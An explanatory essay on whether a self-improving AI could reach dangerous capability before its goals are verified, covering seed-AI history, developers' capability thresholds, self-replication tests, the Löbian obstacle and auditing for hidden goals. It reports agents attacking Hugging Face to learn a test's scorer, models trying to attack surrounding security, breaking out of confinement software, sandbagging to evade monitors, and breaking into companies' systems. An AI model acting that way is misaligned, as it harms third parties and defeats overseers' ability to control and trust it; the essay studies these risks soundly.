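# Could a self-improving AI become dangerous before its goals are verified?

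## The question and the times to be compared

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly, starting from modest ability. Recursive self-improvement is the more general term for AI improving AI so that each gain in ability helps produce the next. People have written about the idea since the 1950s, and have worried for just as long that, if the process runs quickly, a machine could become far more capable than its makers before they know what it will do with that capability.

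An AI's goal system is whatever in it determines which outcomes it works towards. Programmers may have written the goals explicitly, or training may have produced them without anyone specifying them. Verifying a goal system means establishing, to some chosen standard, that its goals are acceptable. A *launch* is the deliberate start of a self-improvement loop in an AI whose goals nobody has verified. Whether a launched AI could become dangerously capable before anyone finished verifying its goals depends on how long each would take. Comparing those times makes little sense until it is clear what the loop consists of.

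### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in a 1959 IBM lecture, which Stafforini quotes. Good argued that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He left open whether this would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the process Good (1962) outlined, people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a baby, and slightly more again to reach that of a baby Newton.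 They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Later writers quote the version in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which is usually dated 1965, its copyright year. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers who repeat the passage usually omit that condition, as Gizmodo pointed out, along with the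 paper's opening sentence, where Good claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's proviso makes docility a condition but includes no way to check for it. Checking would also get harder as the intelligence explosion continued. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but in *Speculations* he declined to guess at the principles of later ones because machines would design them.

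Self-improvement does not necessarily lead to superintelligence. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports the philosopher David Chalmers's argument by induction that it would. If a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, which can produce AI₂, and so on, then after enough steps some AIₙ is superintelligent. The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI. Without it, the gains can shrink at every step and add up to very little. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs. When programmers run it on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it stops improving, at roughly a quarter faster than it began. Whether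 gains in AI research stay proportionate or shrink depends on the returns to research effort, which need to be measured.

### Seed AI

Good's explosion begins with a machine that already beats every human at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the Singularity Institute (a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), put the starting point far lower. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, at which point it can presumably make its own hardware. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion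 site LessWrong, adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention and that the first version would probably have minimal intelligence.

If a weak program can improve itself that far without help, its goals have to be right before it starts. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study nearly as long as a book, is about this problem. It compares two sets of assumptions. A cautious forecaster would expect self-improvement to be slow and to need human help, and would expect takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, to last months or years. The forecaster would also assume that someone could always shut down a first version that went wrong. A cautious engineer should plan for rapid changes that the AI directs itself, a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, and no second chance, which Yudkowsky put as "Get it right the first time". Yudkowsky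 compared this to a toll bridge, whose accountants should assume half the expected traffic while its engineers assume ten times as much, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks.

On that reading, the assumption of a fast takeoff is a safety margin, and it requires only that nobody can rule a fast takeoff out. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. This forecast depends on the dynamics of self-improvement, as Good's argument does, so it also needs a proportionality thesis.

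Yudkowsky separated the content of an AI's goals from the structure that makes the AI want to learn better ones. He argued that with a sound structure, mistakes in content would be small risks because the AI would help to fix them. Its designers therefore did not have to list every correct decision in advance. If the structure itself is broken, however, the AI has no reason to accept a repair. Under the name "controlled ascent", he also proposed a way to restrain the AI's self-improvement.

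### The loop in 2026

The self-improvement under way in 2026 comes mainly from new training runs rather than from a program editing its own text, because a language model such as Anthropic's Claude consists mostly of numbers that training sets automatically. Each run involves a great deal of research, including choosing ideas, writing code, preparing data, running small experiments and interpreting the results. AI agents (models that act over many steps, using software tools) now do much of this work. Hyperdimensional (2026), a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, points out that such work runs on inference compute, the computing power used to run models rather than train them, and that every leading developer has enormously expanded its inference compute. Improvement also comes in successive generations of models. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July,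 August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that the "self" in self-improvement cannot be the code if each generation replaces most of it. He suggested thinking instead of a system that tries to create a different system, one better at achieving the same goals. That fits the succession of models at an AI company quite well, except that nobody can assume the goals stay the same. Yampolskiy also distinguished direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, from an indirect kind in which humans and AI work as a team. He doubted that the human-led research of 2015 counted as self-improvement, because the scientists themselves were not getting better.

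By 2026, it makes sense to treat the whole company as the thing that improves itself, including the model, its agents, the computers they run on and the staff who direct them. The scientists can get more done in a week, although their brains have not changed. Looking at the company also makes it easier to see where someone could intervene, since it has managers and a limited supply of chips, and is subject to a government.

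People disagree about how far humans have left the AI development loop, partly because companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some developers count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, it has been happening for years. Hyperdimensional calls this weak recursion, in which a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, as when metalsmiths used iron to make iron or railways carried the materials for more railway. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Hyperdimensional distinguishes the two by who specifies the tasks, and suspects that at Anthropic human researchers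 very often do.

The evidence from the autumn of 2026 mostly bears this out, and it shows that AI research is partly automated. Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Fortune explains that "leading" meant Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, with humans supervising. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to extracts in Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid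 Slowdown Calls* (2026), read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

AI can speed up research substantially even when it automates only part of the work. Suppose a research project has ten steps, each of which takes a person a week. If AI does eight of them in negligible time, the project takes two weeks, five times faster than before. If AI does nine, the project takes one week. The gain would be smaller in real projects, since people have to read and check what the AI produced. METR (2026) argued that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. Hyperdimensional concedes that weak recursion could bring more rapid progress than anything so far.

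As long as one step needs a person, the project takes at least as long as that person needs to do it, and someone is in a position to notice what is going on and refuse to continue. Once AI does the last step too, the pace depends on computers and on how long experiments take, and the developer has to add supervision deliberately.

### Three times

The time to danger is the time from launch until the AI reaches the chosen dangerous level of capability. The time to verify is the time needed to verify its goals to the chosen standard of assurance, and the time to stop is the time needed to notice that the self-improvement loop is running too fast and halt it. If the time to danger is shorter than the time to verify, the AI reaches the dangerous level before its goals are verified. People can still halt the loop before then if the time to stop is shorter than the time to danger. The figures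 below are invented to illustrate the different cases.

| Time to danger | Time to verify | Time to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 2 weeks | The check finishes before the danger arrives |
| 6 months | 1 year | 2 weeks | The launch outruns verification, but people can halt it |
| 3 days | 1 year | 2 weeks | The launch outruns verification and nobody halts it in time |

The first row is less safe than it looks. If the check finds bad goals after a year, somebody has to shut the loop down, so the time to verify plus the time to shut down must be less than the time to danger. A check also covers only the model that the checkers examined. If a developer trains a successor every two months and assurance takes six, the newest model is always unverified, unless the assurance carries over from one generation to the next. However, verification can begin before the loop does,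 and only the part unfinished at launch counts. If a developer finishes verification before starting the loop, that start does not count as a launch.

To stop a self-improving AI, people must first notice that it is speeding up, and noticing may well take longer than acting. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, with access to internal data that outsiders do not normally get. METR says, in extracts that Zvi quotes, that it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks more than once during that time. A company's own staff should notice a speed-up sooner. But Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI with bad goals would probably succeed in hiding them if it tried. In that case, people might notice the speed-up but see no reason to stop.

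Estimates of the time to danger are based largely on two measures of how capable models are and how quickly that is changing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which METR used to track the company's unreleased models.

A model's task time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

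### What "possible" means

Someone who calls a dangerous launch possible may mean only that no law of nature prevents a system from reaching the dangerous level in the time available. They may be making the stronger claim that some developer already has the chips, electricity, money and starting model to do it. Or they may mean that it is likely, which also depends on what developers want and who can stop them.

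Claims about what is physically possible, what is likely, and what existing computers can do are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky wrote that the first self-modifying transhuman AI would have nearly absolute physical power "at least in potential", a conclusion he based on the physical limits to the speed of self-improvement. He also expected an ultrarapid takeoff, which was a claim about likelihood. Neither claim established whether any computer that existed in 2001 could run such a program.

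Even an unlikely launch can deserve precautions. Yudkowsky compared an AI that affects billions of lives with a traffic-control AI that affects a few million, and argued that by strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the first should weigh as much as the certainty of the second. He said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, but thought the point about stakes was valid. The comparison gives no reason for precautions against a launch that nobody has the means to carry out.

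## Deciding what level of capability is dangerous

Estimating the time to danger requires first deciding what counts as dangerous. An AI might count as dangerous once it can cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biology, once it can survive and copy itself against its operators' wishes, once it can do AI research without people, or only once it can overpower everyone who might oppose it. If the threshold is severe harm, the time may already be zero, because developers have trained models that can arguably cause it without using a runaway loop. It could take years or decades for an AI to become able to overpower everyone, if that ever happens.

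### Severe harm through cyberattack or biology

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks, and "Critical" if it could open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

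A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, called zero-day exploits. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to make known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process itself once someone connects it to the right equipment. These thresholds don't depend on how the model acquired the ability, so a model can reach Critical in either field without having improved itself.

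On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it, and it announced this in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had given no earlier model that rating.

The evidence came from benchmarks and from supervised attacks on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of these flaws from its training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again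 did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

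Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. In its test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on success against hardened targets, but Irregular may have a stricter standard for "fully hardened". The definition also requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system in its own expert-led tests. The Critical rating is therefore partly a judgement, although both are difficult targets and Astra attacked them without expert guidance.

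The biological results are weaker. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability, because it scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra fell short on all four tests for Critical capability, which involve predicting laboratory measurements. On one, about how single mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are difficult to set, and it chose this one through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Predicting measurements well also would not show that a model could make anything.

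Most of the biological thresholds concern how a model could help a person cause harm. If a novice uses a model to make a pathogen, the harmful goal is the novice's, so verifying the model's goals would not remove it. The model's goals matter most when it does harm that nobody asked for, which OpenAI treats as a separate risk in its planning for Astra.

That happened in July 2026, on a small scale compared with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Although their task didn't call for it, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer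 worked, and less to steal the answers.

Astra was not involved in the incident, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. Some outsiders thought the incident showed that this rating was wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out, in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), that a model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another view in the same article is that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. If Wildeford is right, OpenAI's models reached Critical several weeks before the company announced that any had.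 An OpenAI agent later gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

Nobody had strictly verified the goals of these agents, and the same is true of Astra. OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards applied to customer use, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a real improvement in behaviour, but OpenAI cautioned in a later note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

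### Surviving and copying itself

An AI that can copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control can take longer to stop. The developer can switch off its own machines in minutes, but someone then has to find and shut down every other copy, and the copies may resist.

OpenAI calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. Under its definition, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. It must do this without any capability OpenAI already tracks elsewhere, so an AI that spread by breaking into other people's computers would fall under cybersecurity. OpenAI has set no High or Critical threshold for replication because it thought in 2025 that how replication could lead to severe harm was not yet well enough understood.

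*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests for the component skills of self-replication. Its 65 tasks cover four areas: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), getting computers to run them on, getting money and other resources, and persisting on those computers. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts, and on nine of the 20 counting only the hardest versions. It could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting itself up robustly. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that success on these evaluations had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

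AISI also cautioned that an attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where a model would have to complete several such steps in sequence and remain undetected. For example, if replication takes five steps and a model completes each 60% of the time, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). But a model that could fail without anyone noticing could keep trying until it succeeded, so AISI's caution depends largely on the requirement to stay undetected.

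These results are from 2025, and at least one relevant skill has improved a great deal since. OpenAI tests internally whether a model can break through software resembling the outer layers that confine its agents. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these particular pieces of software, because further layers surround them. Like AISI's results, this is evidence about a component skill and does not show that Astra could survive on its own for long.

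Replication does not require self-improvement either. A copy that is no more capable than the original is still a problem if nobody can delete it. But an escaped model might start improving itself where its developer could not see it, if it could get enough computing power.

### Doing AI research without people

An AI that can do all of AI research is dangerous because of what it could produce, not because the ability itself does harm. If a developer lets it work on its own successor, no step of the research has to wait for a person any longer. Human researchers could train such a model without any self-improvement, but once it exists, it makes self-improvement possible.

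The three best-known developers define the level differently. Anthropic defines it in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind defines it in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer and level | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024 |
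| OpenAI, Critical | Improve itself recursively through fully automated research. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainable for several months |
| Anthropic | Bring about "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI development until progress is substantially faster than its historical rate |
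| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

Some of these thresholds describe what an AI can do and others how fast a company is moving, and a company could meet one kind without meeting the other. Partial automation can speed up research several times over, so a company could cross Anthropic's threshold or DeepMind's threshold for acceleration while a person still had to approve every experiment. An AI might also be able to do everything a research team does while a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace.

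The companies also set different thresholds for the speed of progress. OpenAI's example for Critical is progress equal to the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. DeepMind gives no figure. A company moving at three times its old speed would be over Anthropic's 2025 threshold and well short of OpenAI's, though this is only a rough comparison because the two companies measure progress differently and from different starting points.

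Thresholds based on speed also can't be confirmed until much of the acceleration has happened, which is why OpenAI calls its own a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, a developer moving at OpenAI's Critical pace would make 15 months of progress by 2024 standards before it could be sure. OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, should give earlier warning, but it is vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique written before Astra's release, objects that models already surpass people at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for when this adds up to a superhuman scientist. Anthropic's threshold requires separating progress "attributable to AI" from progress due to extra staff and chips, which means estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI.

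OpenAI tests for self-improvement with research tasks of limited size. The test it describes in most detail uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the bugs. That was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level OpenAI takes as a sign of High. In another test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model using a single graphics chip. Astra beat its predecessor there too, though OpenAI notes that the task does not show that a model could design and carry out a full-scale training run. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Anthropic is closer to its own threshold, and said in November that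 it might imminently meet it.

Outsiders have had less chance to check claims about self-improvement than claims about cyberattack. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, independent organisations tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for biological and cyber capabilities, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI itself ran all five evaluations in the self-improvement section of Astra's system card. A developer with a commercial interest in continuing is therefore the main judge of whether its model has reached the threshold most directly concerned with a launch.

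Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. The May revision changed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026), but in September it still judged Astra's cyber capabilities by the 2025 version. Any estimate of when a company will cross its own threshold therefore needs to name the version of the policy.

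### Overpowering all opposition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the highest of these levels a decisive strategic advantage. An agent has one if its technological and other advantages are great enough to let it dominate the world completely. People may survive severe harm from an AI with bad goals and shut it down, but they can't recover from a failed launch if the AI can defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

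The dangerous level of capability depends on the opposition as much as on the AI. A system that could have overwhelmed every computer network of 2015 might fail against networks that other AIs defend, and an AI a year ahead of its nearest rival is in a stronger position than one a week ahead. An AI could in principle gain the advantage without improving itself, if people handed it armies and factories. But Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would make such an advantage much more likely, because the leading project could pull far ahead before any other caught up. The worry about seed AI has mostly been about this route.

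Nobody can directly test an AI's ability to take over the world, but evaluators can test for parts of it. Bostrom listed six areas in which an AI might far exceed people: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Cyber and research tests cover some of these areas, but high scores in hacking would not establish that an AI could hold out against governments prepared to cut off its electricity.

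OpenAI has proposed a limit that would apply well before this point. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, since something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control even if its goals are right. It wants to base shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity gives a single number for a model's general ability. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure the opposition a model would face or what the model has access to, and domination depends on both.

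There is no evidence that any system is near this level. Astra could not break Irregular's fully hardened targets, and it scored below what OpenAI expects of a strong human expert on a test of troubleshooting published laboratory methods. OpenAI also paused some of its work with Astra in August, and the model did not prevent it. A capable enough AI might hide its abilities, and OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This is a reason to treat test scores as lower limits on a model's abilities, but it falls far short of showing that a model that fails at hard cyberattacks could secretly defeat every government.

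If the danger level is severe harm through cyberattack, models whose goals nobody had verified have arguably already reached it, through training that people directed. A rule that applied only to self-improvement would not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the danger level is domination, existing models are still far from it, and the time to danger depends mainly on how quickly a self-improvement loop could get them there.

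## Deciding what would count as a verified goal system, and how long verification takes

How long it takes to verify an AI's goals depends on how much certainty is required. Strict verification is a proof, or something close to one, that the goals are as intended and will survive self-modification. Practical assurance is evidence from tests, audits and inspection that the goals are acceptable. Developers can gather some of this evidence about a new model in days or weeks. Nobody has strictly verified the goals of a modern general-purpose AI, and nobody knows when that might become possible.

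### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which scores outcomes. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

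If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting, so Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is the best available, not just a small step up that blocks a larger one. But the machine must pass up every improvement it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine would also run out of time and memory before finding many of the existing proofs.

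The design goes a long way towards making goals survive self-modification, because each rewrite has to score well on the utility function the machine already has. But someone has to supply that function. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the expected sum of all future rewards,

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life and the rewards arrive as input signals. If the machine could raise this sum by seizing control of the signals, a rewrite that helped it do so would count as an improvement. The proofs would be correct and the goal would still be wrong.

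### The Löbian obstacle

A self-improving agent also has to reason about what its successor will decide. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with doing this by proof, which they called the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The proof must be in some formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

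Suppose the suggestion is to hand over to a successor that works in the same way and uses the same theory T.

1. To accept, the agent must prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as the fallback would.
2. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take the fallback action or take some action for which it has found a proof in T.
3. If the successor takes the fallback action, there is no problem. If it takes another action, the agent has to get from "T proves that this action is good enough" to "this action is good enough".
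4. To do that, T must itself prove, for each such statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about φ only if it can already prove φ.

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement itself. The agent has no such proof about its successor's actions, because it cannot predict which action a more capable successor will choose. So it cannot justify the handover, even to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

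If the missing principle were added to T as an extra axiom, Löb's theorem would let T prove that every possible action was at least as good as the fallback, including disastrous ones. Fallenstein and Soares show how this could go wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that a button eventually gets pressed. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so the agent waits. Each later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

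This difficulty arises when a machine has to approve its own successors, as it would in a self-improvement loop that ran without people. People checking the agent from outside do not have it, because a mathematician who believes that T proves only true things can go from "T proves it" to "it is true".

In the simplest of several partial solutions, the agent's theory gets weaker with each rewrite. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is ZFC plus the assumption that ZFC's proofs are trustworthy, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it is back at ZFC and cannot justify an eighth in this way. Fallenstein and Soares consider another construction more promising. It uses an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which can be used to show that the next is trustworthy, so the rewriting need not stop. This works only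 for statements that say, roughly, that something a computer could check holds at every moment, for example that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t, for every t.

Other proposals limit what the successor may do or change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean fencing off parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the logics of knowledge and belief used in most models of agency become inconsistent when the agent can reason about itself, and offers two replacements.

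Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle, since Löb's theorem does not apply to them directly. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when such an agent would have no motive to change itself. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later version of itself. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, their first proof also assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as sketches, with "a long way to go" before the work yields much practical advice. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system still fell into the procrastination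 paradox. The design in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Claude's goals are unverified because no one has a way to state and prove a theorem about what a language model is trying to do. The model's billions of numbers contain no line that states a goal. The Löbian obstacle would arise only after someone had a way to write such proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) noted that AI had recently succeeded because researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. Fallenstein and Soares admit that it's unrealistic to suppose an agent will reason about its environment in formal logic, though they expect self-improving AIs to use logic when they need to be very sure of a property of their successors' code.

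### What the theorem would have to say

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for building human-level AI, objected that friendliness has no agreed formal statement, so there is nothing definite to prove. People disagree about what an AI should do with great power, and any short formula is likely to leave out something they care about. Fallenstein and Soares quote Goertzel's own aim, an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", and point out that their agent roughly fits this description. Its fallback is to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world, and any benefit has to come from the suggestions.

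The "guaranteed safe AI" programme avoids part of Goertzel's objection by proving something narrower. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) counts a system as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that it will break a safety specification. The guarantee requires a specification, a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, and a verifier that uses the model to check the AI against the specification. The specification doesn't have to capture friendliness. For an AI that controls a chemical plant, it might require only that the pressure stay below some limit, and engineers could model the plant well enough to check that.

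Critics doubt that anyone could write an adequate world model for an AI that works among people and computers and keeps redesigning itself. The guarantee holds only relative to the model, which is supposed to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and a simple mistake in the model can defeat the guarantee. During several cybersecurity tests between January and July 2026, Claude models had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test environment, although according to both their instructions and Anthropic's staff they had none. The models broke into real companies' systems. A proof that they could harm nobody could still have been valid for the environment as its designers described it.

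A guarantee of this kind also concerns what an AI does under stated conditions, and an AI with bad goals could satisfy it while those conditions held. That may be enough to use the AI safely in a plant, but it does not show that the AI's goals are fit for a self-improvement loop, in which both its abilities and its surroundings would change.

### Tests, audits and inspection

Developers rely on practical checks instead. They run behavioural tests, in which they put a model in difficult situations and record what it does. They audit models for hidden objectives by questioning them at length, supplying the first words of their answers or giving them raw text to continue. They also inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, for patterns associated with deception or particular ideas.

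To test these methods, researchers train models to have a known flaw and see whether auditors can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was also trained not to admit it. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Using ordinary chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which has a helper model write many varied passages for the investigated model to continue.

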